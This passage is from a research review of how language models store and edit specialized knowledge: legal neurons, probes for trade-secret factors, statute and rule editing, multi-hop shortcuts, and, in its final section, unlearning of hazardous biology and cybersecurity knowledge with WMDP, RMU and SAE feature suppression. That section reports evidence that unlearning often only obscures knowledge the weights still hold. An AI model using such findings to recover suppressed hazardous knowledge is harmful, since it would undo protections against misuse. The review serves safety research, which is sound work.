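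Onami and colleagues then excluded from each test's list the neurons that appeared in the top 0.5% for all seven tests. Llama had 2,055 of these shared neurons, more than a third of each list, and GPT-OSS-20B had none. In every model, switching off the remaining neurons on a test's list mainly affected that test. This result depends on the cutoff. Switching off the top 1% brought scores on every test near zero, while switching off the top 0.3% gave clearly specific effects for only a few combinations of model and test. The researchers chose 0.5% because the specialization was clearest there. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues' choice of budget determined whether they found a circuit for a programming language.

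In five of the models, the neurons for the three legal tests overlapped more than was typical. In the Gemma models and GPT-OSS-20B, switching off the neurons for one legal test also weakly tended to harm performance on the other two. Onami and colleagues suggest that some components serve law in general, across jurisdictions. The tests are in different languages, so a shared language alone cannot explain the overlap.

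The legal neurons may partly reflect the tests' shared multiple-choice format. In four models, they overlapped substantially with the neurons for MedQA and PIQA, the only other multiple-choice tests. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes multiple-choice answering as two stages, in which a model decides on the answer's content and then connects it to an option's symbol, such as B. Neurons that make this connection would matter for all five multiple-choice tests but not for mathematics or translation, so removing only the neurons common to all seven tests would leave them in the "legal" set. Format cannot explain all of the overlap, because in GPT-OSS-20B the legal neurons overlapped instead with those for MedQA and GSM8K, a mathematics test.

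Even if some neurons serve law in general, they cannot fully explain how a model answers the question about the 16-year-old. The model has to distinguish California's rule from Germany's, and neurons that work the same way for both would not do that.

### Does the format of the question move the neurons?

Meng and colleagues traced the recall of simple facts mainly to the middle MLP layers. Onami and colleagues found their top neurons there in some models but not others.

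| Model | Top 0.5% of neurons | After removing the shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-E4B | Mild concentration in middle MLP layers | Clearer concentration in middle MLP layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention keys and queries, in roughly the first two thirds of the layers | Middle MLP layers for LEXam, LexGLUE, MedQA and PIQA |
| OLMo-3-7B | Same as Llama | Middle MLP layers for LEXam |
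| GPT-OSS-20B | Attention keys and queries | No change, since it has no shared neurons |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B | MLP layers, keys and queries throughout the model | MLP layers throughout the model |

They suggest that the middle-layer finding may depend on the format and content of the input. Earlier studies used short texts about general knowledge, whereas questions in law, medicine and mathematics can be several sentences long and have a complex structure. One earlier study they cite, *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* by Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), also scored neurons using gradients and found most of its culture neurons in shallow to middle MLP layers.

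The results give this suggestion little support, although it is reasonable. All seven models answered the same questions, so question length cannot explain why Gemma differs from Llama. Within each model, the pattern was broadly the same on all seven tests, including PIQA, whose questions are usually short. The neurons' locations therefore varied more with the model than with the task. Choe and colleagues also found differences between model families on simple facts, with short prompts.

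The Llama results even count against the suggestion. Once the researchers removed the shared neurons, the concentration in the middle MLP layers reappeared for two of the three legal tests, even though the questions were just as long. Much of Llama's apparent reliance on attention may therefore come from neurons that it needs for almost any task.

Important attention neurons would be consistent with the standard account, because attention has to carry the answer to the end of the prompt. A score that covers queries and keys would probably also give attention a large role for a simple factual prompt such as "The Space Needle is in". Onami and colleagues did not include any simple facts, so they could not check this.

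To test the format explanation, researchers could ask one model for the age of adulthood in Germany in three ways: as a sentence to complete, as a multiple-choice question and as part of a long case. They could then do the same with the location of the Space Needle. If the important neurons changed with the format but not with the subject, the result would support Onami and colleagues' explanation.

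### Legal factors and the words that express them

Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, asked whether a model represents the facts that lawyers consider important. They used a catalog of 26 factors in US trade secret disputes, each favoring one side. For example, it helps the defendant if the secret's owner took no security measures, and it helps the owner if the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement.

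Real cases contain many factors at once, so Zhang and Ashley had a language model write short passages that each center on one factor. A second model labeled the passages and a third settled disagreements. The final set has 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without any. People who checked 220 of the passages without seeing the labels agreed with 217 of the labels.

Zhang and Ashley ran the passages through Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B and averaged the residual stream over each passage at three depths. A linear probe at the best depth had an AUC of at least 0.998 on new passages for every factor in every model. Single SAE features had AUCs from 0.86 to 1.00. At the middle depth, five selected features averaged about 0.99, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for five random ones.

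A much simpler classifier that used no language model did almost as well as the probes, and its AUC was also nearly perfect. It used TF-IDF, which counts words and pairs of words and gives more weight to those that occur in few passages. Three of the four passages that Zhang and Ashley print as examples of missing security measures mention a shared drive with no access controls, so a classifier could recognize many such passages by the phrase "access controls".

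Word counts alone already give an AUC close to 1, so the study cannot show whether the probes detect a legal concept or just the words that express it. The models may well represent the concepts, but testing this would require passages in which the same words have a different legal meaning. Zhang and Ashley suggest passages in which someone other than the company takes the security measures. A classifier that relies on security vocabulary would misclassify these, while one that tracks the legal factor should not.

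Their features for reverse engineering show how a high AUC can hide a failure to make a legal distinction. One factor is that a competitor could have learned the secret by taking the product apart, and another is that the defendant actually did so. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same SAE feature was the best single detector of both. Its AUC for actual reverse engineering was 0.951, but passages about the mere possibility make up only about 3.5% of the negative examples. Suppose a feature could not tell the two factors apart at all but was perfect otherwise:

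AUC = 0.965 × 1 + 0.035 × 0.5 ≈ 0.98

The feature could therefore get this score by detecting only the topic of reverse engineering. The full probes scored above 0.98, so they must separate the two factors to some extent, but they might do so using words such as "could" and "did".

The best depth for a single feature varied by factor, and the middle depth was best for fewer than half of the factors in each model. The best depth typically beat the next best by only about 0.01, so these locations mean little. The disease-chapter features in hospital notes were similarly readable at almost every layer. Zhang and Ashley did not suppress or amplify any features, so it is unknown whether the models use them.

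### Editing statutes

*LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested whether editing methods can update a model's knowledge of the law. Law students wrote fictional amendments to 180 articles of China's Criminal Law and Civil Code. Each amendment came with a question about a case, and the amendment changed the answer. For ROME, one of the editing methods, the subject was the article's number and the object was its full text. An article of the Criminal Law averages about 136 Chinese characters, whereas the new answers in CounterFact average about seven English letters.

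The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one of the four models, Baichuan2-13B. Knowledge Neurons is an older method that finds and edits individual neurons. Self-Edit fine-tunes the model on the new articles together with questions and answers about them.

| Method | Recites the new article exactly | Answers the question about a case |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 1.1 | 42.2 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 1.1 | 42.2 |
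| ROME | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.7 | 44.4 |
| Self-Edit | 100.0 | 46.7 |
| New article included in the prompt | 32.2 | 64.4 |

After editing with ROME, the models could barely recite the new articles, and three of the four scored zero on the questions about cases. ROME had damaged the output of those three so badly that they never named an article when asked which one a text came from.

Much of this damage comes from the number of edits, since Wang and colleagues applied all 180 to the same layer. When they edited one chapter of the law at a time, Baichuan2-13B answered 35.6% of the case questions correctly instead of none. The collapse after repeated MEMIT edits in medicine suggests that the problem is not limited to law. Wang and colleagues also did not test short legal facts, such as the age of adulthood, which ROME might handle much better.

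### What transfers to law?

Probes and SAE features give interpretable results on legal text, as they do in medicine. On current evidence, an auditor could use them to detect that a model is processing text about reverse engineering, but not to establish that it understands why a court cares whether someone actually reverse engineered a product or only could have.

It is unclear whether the same layers matter for legal facts as for simple ones. The middle MLP layers stand out in the Gemma models. They also stand out in Llama and OLMo on some legal tests, once the shared neurons are removed. This fits the account of simple facts, but nobody has compared legal and simple facts in the same model and format, or identified which token positions matter in a legal question.

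None of these studies traces the steps by which a model reaches a legal answer. Yang and colleagues' questions would be a good starting point because they keep the facts of a case the same and change only the jurisdiction. Researchers could patch activations between the German and Californian versions of the membership question to see where the model brings in the jurisdiction's rule. They could then keep the jurisdiction fixed and change only whether the minor paid with pocket money. If the model retrieves the rule before applying it to the facts, changing the jurisdiction should affect earlier processing than changing the method of payment.

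ROME edits have not transferred to whole statutes, though this may be due more to the length of the articles and the number of edits than to the articles' legal content. The experiments show that suppression can ruin a model's score on a legal test while largely sparing its scores on other tests. A low score does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge, since a model that scores 0% on multiple-choice questions may still know the law but be unable to name an option.

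## What changes when the knowledge is a rule or needs a long answer?

A statute is a text to recite and also a rule to apply, and models edited with ROME could do neither with the amended Chinese laws. Technical knowledge often makes both demands. The score of a single token, which most studies of simple facts use, is not enough when the answer is long, because the probability of the whole answer is a product:

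P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 given token 1) × P(token 3 given tokens 1 and 2) × …

If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.99, it will produce the whole answer only 37% of the time. A doctor could explain the same diagnosis in many ways, so a low probability for one wording doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. Averaging the token probabilities can instead overstate what the model knows, because it can hide a small but serious error. The formulas √(a × b) and √(a + b) are almost identical, but only the first gives the geometric mean.

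*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of this second problem. The researchers trained models to follow a trip-booking procedure in conversation. A model trained with LoRA predicted the tokens of new conversations better than a fully fine-tuned model, with a loss of 0.81 compared with 0.89 (lower is better). But when another language model graded how well each followed the procedure, from 1 to 5, the LoRA model scored 2.54 and the fully fine-tuned model 4.11. The LoRA model nearly always reached the end of a conversation, but often by skipping decisions or leaving out required information.

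Even a simple fact can be hard to use in a longer answer. *ScEdit* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) edited facts such as the manufacturer of the Panamera, changing it from Porsche to Ford, and then asked how to book a maintenance service for the car. GPT-4 wrote instructions based on the old fact. The test cut these off just before the old answer and checked whether the edited model gave a higher probability to the old company or the new one. In Llama 3, MEMIT's success rate fell from 98.63% on the original statement to 58.86% in the instructions. This test may underestimate how well the edits work, because GPT-4 wrote the preceding steps to suit the old fact. It also checks only one position, so it cannot show whether the rest of the instructions would be right.

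### One rule in three forms

A person who knows a rule can usually state it as a formula, describe it in words and apply it to a case. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested all three with RuleEdit-200, a set of 200 rules from mathematics and introductory physics. Each rule comes with a false replacement for use in editing experiments. The geometric mean is one example:

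| Form | True rule | False replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | √(a × b) | √(a + b) |
| Description | The square root of the product | The square root of the sum |
| Instance, for 16 and 9 | 12 | 5 |

The researchers first used causal tracing to study the true rules in four models, treating each rule's name, such as "geometric mean", as the subject. The table shows the MLP layers with the strongest effects.

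| Model | Formulas and descriptions | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2–4 | 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | 3–5 | 12–14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7–9 | 15–16 |

In all four models, the effects were strongest at the last token of the rule's name, which matches what Meng and colleagues found for simple facts. So this part of the standard account seems to hold for short rules. This is not very surprising for formulas, since "The formula for the geometric mean of a and b is" has a subject, a relation and an object, much like a question about a country's capital.

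Wang and colleagues take the difference between layers to mean that the model stores formulas and descriptions in early layers and instances in middle ones. But a model could also store the rule once and use it differently for each kind of prompt. For example, one instance prompt is "The geometric mean of 3, 9, and 27 is", and the expected answer is 9. The model has to recall the rule and then do arithmetic that the formula prompt does not require.

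The arithmetic cannot take place at the traced position in this prompt, because the model processes the word "mean" before the numbers. But it could still affect the result. The later tokens, where the model does the calculation, may draw on the state at "mean" from a deeper layer than tokens that only state a formula do. The layer gap would then reflect when the model uses the rule rather than where it stores it. Researchers could test this by giving the model 16 and 9 and tracing the answer "√(16 × 9)" instead of "12". If the peak moved back to the early layers, the arithmetic would be the likely cause of the gap.

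The prompts also make the instance results hard to interpret. A model could answer the example about 3, 9 and 27 by copying the middle number. Before any edit, GPT-J could describe the geometric mean correctly, but it gave the geometric mean of 3 and 4 as 3.5, their ordinary average. Studies of simple facts usually exclude items that the model gets wrong, but Wang and colleagues do not describe doing so. The 1,000 prompts they traced for each form were 200 prompts repeated five times.

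### Editing the three forms separately

Wang and colleagues then developed an editing method based on MEMIT. It makes one change to the early layers for a rule's formula and description, and another to the middle layers for its instance. They measured whether the new rule holds across all three forms ("rule understanding") and whether the model applies it to new numbers ("instance portability"). Averaged over the four models, the method outperformed the strongest alternative, stating the new rule in the prompt, by 50.19 percentage points on rule understanding and 13.91 points on instance portability.

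Some of these gains come from the new method receiving all three forms of the rule, while the alternatives received one form at a time and had to generalize from it to the other two. A further experiment separates this advantage from that of choosing the right layers. The table shows the results for Qwen2-7B, in percent.

| Method | Rule understanding | Instance portability |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form at a time | 19.63 | 39.92 |
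| New rule stated in the prompt, one form at a time | 29.13 | 50.58 |
| All three forms, same layers | 82.50 | 50.58 |
| All three forms edited separately, instances in middle layers | 84.88 | 63.92 |
| Full method | 87.63 | 64.58 |

Supplying all three forms accounts for most of the gain in rule understanding. But moving the instance edit to the middle layers seems to help the model apply the rule, since instance portability rose by about 13 points in Qwen2-7B and 5 points in Llama-3-8B. This could be because those layers suit instances, or because edits in different layers interfere less with each other. Swapping the two layer ranges would help distinguish these explanations.

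Individual edits show that the three forms can be only loosely connected. After one edit to the law of refraction, GPT-J applied the false rule correctly to new numbers but gave a different formula when the researchers reworded the request. After the edit to the geometric mean, it correctly applied the false rule to 12 and 13, giving √25 = 5. But when asked for the formula for the arithmetic mean, it began to write about the geometric mean.

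The benchmark also leaves out the rules that would be most informative about specialized knowledge. Wang and colleagues excluded rules that were very long, had many conditions or depended on extensive assumptions from a particular field. The law on minors' contracts, with its exception for pocket money, would probably have been excluded.

### Why one edit is not enough for a long answer

ROME and MEMIT fit a change at one token of the prompt. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, argue that such a change has less and less influence as the answer gets longer. In their tests, the performance of MEMIT and AlphaEdit dropped sharply once the target was longer than about 30 tokens. Their own method, AnyEdit, divides the answer into chunks and edits the model once for each:

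log P(answer) = log P(chunk 1) + log P(chunk 2 given chunk 1) + …

For each chunk, AnyEdit gives the model the question and all earlier chunks, and finds a change to one internal state that makes that chunk more likely. It then updates the weights to produce those changed states. The table shows how closely Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers matched the target text on two benchmarks, UnKEBench and the CounterFact part of AKEW. The score, ROUGE-L, measures overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 100.

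| Method | UnKEBench | UnKEBench, reworded question | AKEW | AKEW, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.7 | 23.5 | 15.7 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 23.7 | 22.4 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| MEMIT | 30.5 | 28.7 | 32.2 | 16.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 26.6 | 25.9 | 25.0 | 13.8 |
| AnyEdit | 93.0 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 46.5 |

AnyEdit also did better than earlier methods on a new collection of mathematics, code, chemistry, news and poetry whose entries were up to 458 tokens long. So length was a large part of the problem, and locate-then-edit methods can insert long technical texts if they edit enough positions.

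However, a model can reproduce a text without being able to use the information in it. A proof with one wrong sign would still score close to 100. AnyEdit also fits each later edit to the text before it, so the edits may work only if the model starts its answer in the expected way. This could explain why the AKEW score fell by half when the researchers reworded the question. Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed in a similar way when trained on only one version of each biography.

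### Finding neurons without reading the long answer

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, avoided the problem of measuring long answers by making each question multiple choice, so the model, Llama-2-7B, had to give only the letter of the right option. They estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to that letter by raising the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps. They gave less weight to neurons that mattered for many questions and removed those that mattered for the most questions, some of which just promoted option letters or common words. This left an average of 12 to 17 neurons per question, depending on the subject or language.

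They compared 552 questions from six school subjects, such as chemistry and computer science, with 600 simple facts in six languages. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two kinds of knowledge in the same model and format. They doubled the activation of the chosen neurons, or set it to zero, and calculated

specificity = average change on related questions / average change on unrelated questions

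| Questions | Neurons doubled | Neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in six languages | 41.2 | 36.0 |
| School subjects | 4.4 | 5.6 |

The neurons for simple facts were therefore far more specific. But the difference may be due more to language than to the type of knowledge. If the unrelated questions for a French fact were in Arabic or Japanese, neurons that respond to French would appear very specific to the fact even if they had little to do with it. A fairer test would compare simple facts with school subjects in one language.

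The method also identifies neurons for recognizing an answer. Elhelo and colleagues found that models use partly different components to recognize answers and to write them, so these neurons may not be the ones that matter when the model writes its own explanation.

### Facts with consequences

A change to a rule or fact should also change whatever follows from it. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, give the example of a model edited to place the next Olympic Games in France instead of Japan. When asked for the continent, the model should now answer "Europe". It may still answer "Asia" if it has learned a direct link between the Games and Asia, which the edit did not change. The researchers call such a link a shortcut.

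The researchers edited facts in GPT-J and Llama-2-7B and asked questions that combined two to four facts, with three wordings of each question. Depending on the model and editing method, 15% to 24% of the chains had at least one failure in which the model recalled every new fact separately but still gave the old final answer. These failures were more common when the first and last items in the chain often appeared together in Wikipedia, as expected under the shortcut explanation. Switching off neurons linked to likely shortcuts made the failures less frequent, but changed the success rate by at most about three percentage points.

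Technical knowledge probably has many shortcuts of this kind. For example, a medical textbook may explain why two drugs interact and also warn doctors not to combine them. A model edited to change the explanation could still repeat the warning.

The model may also give an old answer without using a shortcut, because the edit may have changed the fact in a part of the model that it does not use for the longer question. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) explains how this could happen. Suppose a model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and a user asks what language people speak in John Doe's city. Some components must store the new fact, others must process the question in a way that retrieves "Tokyo", and a third group must turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese". Feng and colleagues call the components that retrieve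 and process the fact "extractive structures".

An early draft, *How do language models generalize to implications of facts they are trained on?*, tests this account in OLMo-7B with 20 invented people and 20 cities. In one version, the new fact came first in the chain, as in the Tokyo example. In the other, the new fact came second. The model learned which person was associated with a city, and had to name that person when given a landmark in the city. The researchers also froze some layers during training, so that the model had to store the new fact in the others. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the candidates, where 0 is best and about 9.5 is chance.

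| Layers trained | New first fact | Its consequence | New second fact | Its consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First two thirds | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| Last third | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The model learned the fact perfectly in every case, but it could work out the consequence only if the fact was in the right part of the network. This makes sense if the model works through the chain from earlier to later layers, because a first fact stored in a late layer becomes available only after the layers that would use it. It also helps reconcile Meng and colleagues with Hase and colleagues, since many layers may work for stating a fact but not for using it. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* reports two routes by which models retrieve newly learned facts, one at the subject's tokens and one at the last token of the prompt, and some facts need both.

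Feng and colleagues also found that training order matters. They taught OLMo invented relations in which a person's link to a city determined their link to an animal. The model could apply this pattern to new people if it learned the cities before the animals, or both together, but not if it learned the animals first. A model may therefore need to see consequences of facts it already knows before it can work out similar consequences itself.

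How the model represents a fact matters as well. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) taught eleven models arbitrary labels based on existing facts, such as "crab" for places in Europe, and checked whether a model that learned the label for Paris would also give it to Munich. Across 70 relations, models generalized best when a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from their activations before the new training. Within each model, this correlation was 0.87 to 0.92, and it stayed at 0.70 or above after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts and for several other factors. A model that can state a technical fact may therefore still be unable to build on it, although these results cover only the first token of each answer.

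### Letting the model reason in steps

The experiments on shortcuts required models to answer immediately. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, argue that such tests underestimate what edited models can do. An edit specifies only how the model should complete one prompt, so a successful edit does not guarantee the right answer to a question about the edited fact's consequences. However, a capable model can recall that fact first and then reason from it.

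Ye and colleagues tested this by asking edited models about the consequences of the new fact in an ordinary chat. Another language model graded how well the answers fit that fact. For Qwen3.5-9B, the score rose from 6.4 out of 100 before editing to 65.8 after ROME edits. The model reasoned step by step in 81.3% of its correct answers. Most answers were either completely right or completely wrong, as one would expect if the model either retrieves the new fact and reasons from it or does not use it at all.

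This result is much more encouraging than the earlier ones, but the edits still had serious side effects. When asked about a different property of the same subject, the ROME-edited model preferred the newly inserted answer to the correct one 67% of the time. The benefit of reasoning also depends on the knowledge and the model. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao et al. (2025) found that models struggled to use newly trained knowledge in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar examples. Written reasoning can lead a model back to its old answer, as it did after some of the medical edits.

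### Has anyone traced a whole procedure?

A procedure combines most of these difficulties. It takes a long answer to describe, its steps follow rules, and the right next step depends on what has happened so far. Dennis and colleagues studied the weight changes needed to learn three procedures, the largest an insurance claims process with 55 steps and 2,381 possible routes. Full fine-tuning changed each weight matrix in many independent directions, with an average effective rank of 761 to 1,026, while a ROME edit has a rank of 1. Even the best rank-128 approximation would capture only 43% to 51% of the change, measured by the sum of its squared values.

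Dennis and colleagues conclude that procedural knowledge is spread widely through the weights. But they did not run the same analysis on simple facts, and full fine-tuning might spread its changes widely whatever the model is learning. The training conversations also taught the model much besides the procedure, such as how to talk about destinations and budgets. For the travel procedure, LoRA did worse at rank 128 than at rank 16, so too low a rank was probably not its only problem. The results are a good reason to doubt that a single ROME edit could teach or remove a procedure, but they do not show where a model stores one.

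Other research on procedures examines only what models write. *StepBench* (2026) tests whether they can find missing or incorrect steps in 6,885 real procedures, and *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tests whether they can carry out a series of arithmetic operations given in the prompt. No published study seems to trace a procedure inside a model from the first step to the last.

Researchers could begin with one decision in the insurance process. Using two conversations that differ only in whether the customer has sent a required document, they could patch activations between them to find what makes the model ask for the document or move on. They could then follow the effect into later steps. Because a model reads its own earlier output, a later step may depend on a decision stored in its activations or just on the words it has already written. To separate the two, researchers could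 change the activations while keeping the written text the same, then change the text while keeping the activations the same.

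## Does removing knowledge work as well on hazardous subjects as on simple facts?

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. For simple facts, the result depends a lot on which components researchers change, and interpretability research has helped them choose. For hazardous subjects, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon, several methods lower test scores almost to the level of guessing. But few of these methods use evidence about where the model stores the subject, and they can damage related legitimate knowledge. The most durable results so far come from controlling what a model learns during training.

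### Forgetting who plays basketball

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing does not show which layer to edit. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a problem with causal tracing, not with localization in general. Causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the output, so it can give high ranks to those that extract the answer late in the model and format it. If an edit disables only these components, the model can still use the fact to answer other kinds of question. Guo and colleagues instead searched for the MLP layers that look up a fact and add it to the subject's representation, which is the enrichment step in the standard account.

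They identified these layers in two ways. For the athletes from the Google DeepMind study, they trained probes to read the sport from the model's activations and chose the layers over which the probes' accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many different answers for such a probe, so they first found the components that directly raise the answer's score, then chose the MLP layers that contribute most to that score through those components.

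In one test, researchers tried to remove a model's knowledge of which athletes play basketball while keeping its knowledge of which play baseball and American football. They trained only the chosen components. They penalized the model for giving a high probability to the correct sport for a basketball player, and rewarded it for naming other athletes' sports correctly and for predicting ordinary text well. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after this training. MMLU measures general ability with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine.

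| Components trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Chosen at random | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Training the components chosen by causal tracing appeared to remove the model's knowledge of most of the basketball players, but the model still picked the right sport 84.9% of the time in multiple choice. Training the lookup layers lowered this to 11.0%. But training the whole model worked nearly as well, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding a bad choice of components.

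The figure of 11.0% is also well below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four sports, which suggests something other than forgetting. The answer to every target fact is basketball, so a model can do well on this test by learning to avoid that answer.

Guo and colleagues ruled out this shortcut with a harder test, training models to give a wrong sport for each of 16 or 64 athletes drawn from all three sports. On multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup layers beat the other methods by more than 40 percentage points. After edits based on causal tracing, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly in early layers. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup layers carried over best to multiple-choice questions and changed slightly fewer neighboring facts. These results are some of the best evidence that understanding how a model recalls facts helps researchers change them.

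### A stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Researchers cannot publish a dataset of dangerous facts for others to practice on, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. According to *ICCU* (2026), which describes another unlearning method, 1,273 of these cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. The questions test knowledge that leads up to, is close to or is part of the hazardous knowledge. Experts wrote them and removed anything they considered sensitive.

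The concern is whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. Testing that directly takes experts and extensive manual work, and developers keep such tests private. Anyone can run a multiple-choice test and grade it automatically, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model could help with an attack. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into a working sequence of steps.

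The multiple-choice format also lets a model score above chance without knowing the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. A fall in a model's score could therefore come partly from losing such shortcuts rather than from losing knowledge.

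Some questions are not hazardous either. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a check of 128 cybersecurity questions in which people judged 20 to be harmless. A model that started at 58% and lost only the dangerous knowledge should then score about

(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) / 128 ≈ 30%

So a model that scores 25% on these questions has probably lost some harmless knowledge as well.

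### Scrambling a subject with RMU

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), along with the benchmark. RMU doesn't use the benchmark questions. It takes a collection of documents about the hazardous subject and a collection of ordinary text, and trains the model to minimize

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is the average squared distance between the model's activations on hazardous text and one fixed random vector, scaled to be large. Minimizing this loss replaces a meaningful internal state with a meaningless one that later layers can't process well. The retain loss is the average squared distance between the new and original activations on ordinary text, and α sets the balance between the two losses. The method changes only three layers, but it does not first locate the knowledge.

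The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Three earlier methods that the researchers tried on Zephyr-7B removed less knowledge than RMU and lowered MMLU scores much more. RMU's small effect on the MMLU average is misleading, though. The model kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science, but its scores on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the targets, fell sharply. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if all counted equally, a fall of 30 percentage points in two of them would lower the average by only 2 × 30 / 57, or about 1.1 points.

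Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure whether the benefits would outweigh the loss of general ability. For the retain loss, they used ordinary text from Wikipedia. They also had collections of harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better without them, since training on text close to the target tended to restore the hazardous knowledge. This problem does not arise when editing a simple fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

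It is also doubtful that RMU removes the knowledge. Linear probes trained on the treated model's activations did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that RMU does more than hide the answers. But they also say RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes so few layers. A probe would fail on scrambled activations even if the weights still held the knowledge.

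Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, found another sign of scrambling. After RMU, a small Gemma model chose option A for 62% of the biology questions, up from 25%. If the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always chose A would score close to chance whatever it knew. Onami and colleagues' experiments on law had a similar weakness, since models with important neurons switched off often seemed unable to give a usable answer.

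### Suppressing the features of a subject

Farrell and colleagues wanted a method whose effects a person could interpret, so they used SAE features in two Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters. They counted a model as knowing an answer only if it answered the question correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, and they tested unlearning only on those questions. One model answered 560 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, but only 172 of them in every order. This selection resembles the usual practice of studying only simple facts that a model recalls well.

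The researchers chose features that were often active on hazardous documents and rarely active on Wikipedia text. In a case study of one feature, setting its activity to zero whenever it came on had no noticeable effect. They had to set it to a negative value, which pushes the model's internal state away from the concept. Doing this with 10 to 20 features removed much of the knowledge the test measured. It harmed answers to unrelated questions more than RMU did, but interfered less with the model's ability to predict ordinary web text.

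Farrell and colleagues also tested what the features were doing by keeping them as triggers but pushing the model in the direction of other, randomly chosen features. In one model this worked much worse, so the direction mattered. In the other it worked about as well, which suggests that the original features served mainly to detect biology, and that any large enough disturbance would then have spoiled the answer. Neither model's weights changed, so the knowledge was still there.

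The side effects on legitimate biology could be larger than reported. One feature the researchers examined closely responded to general ideas such as adaptation and natural selection. They tested the model's other knowledge in history, geography, computer science and human aging, so their results would not show whether it could still explain evolution.

### Results from 2026

Newer methods have only slightly improved the balance between removing knowledge and preserving general ability. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), the most aggressive methods brought WMDP scores close to chance but substantially lowered MMLU scores. The paper's own method left Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B with lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU did, though the MMLU scores were still below those of the original models. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) also reports WMDP scores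 close to chance, with less damage to MMLU scores than aggressive methods cause. It suggests that a model's unsupported or unstable answers can help locate compact places to intervene. If that holds up, localization may be more useful for hazardous subjects than the SAE results imply.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47%, which is almost at chance, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Because the weights are unchanged, they must still contain all of the model's knowledge of cybersecurity.

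The paper also reports that the choice of layer matters more for WMDP than for facts about fictional authors. It attributes this to WMDP questions requiring more reasoning, while questions about the fictional authors require only recall. The difference could also come from how the models learned the material. A model learns about the fictional authors in a short burst of extra training, whereas hazardous knowledge, as *ICCU* points out, overlaps with much of what a model learned from its original training text.

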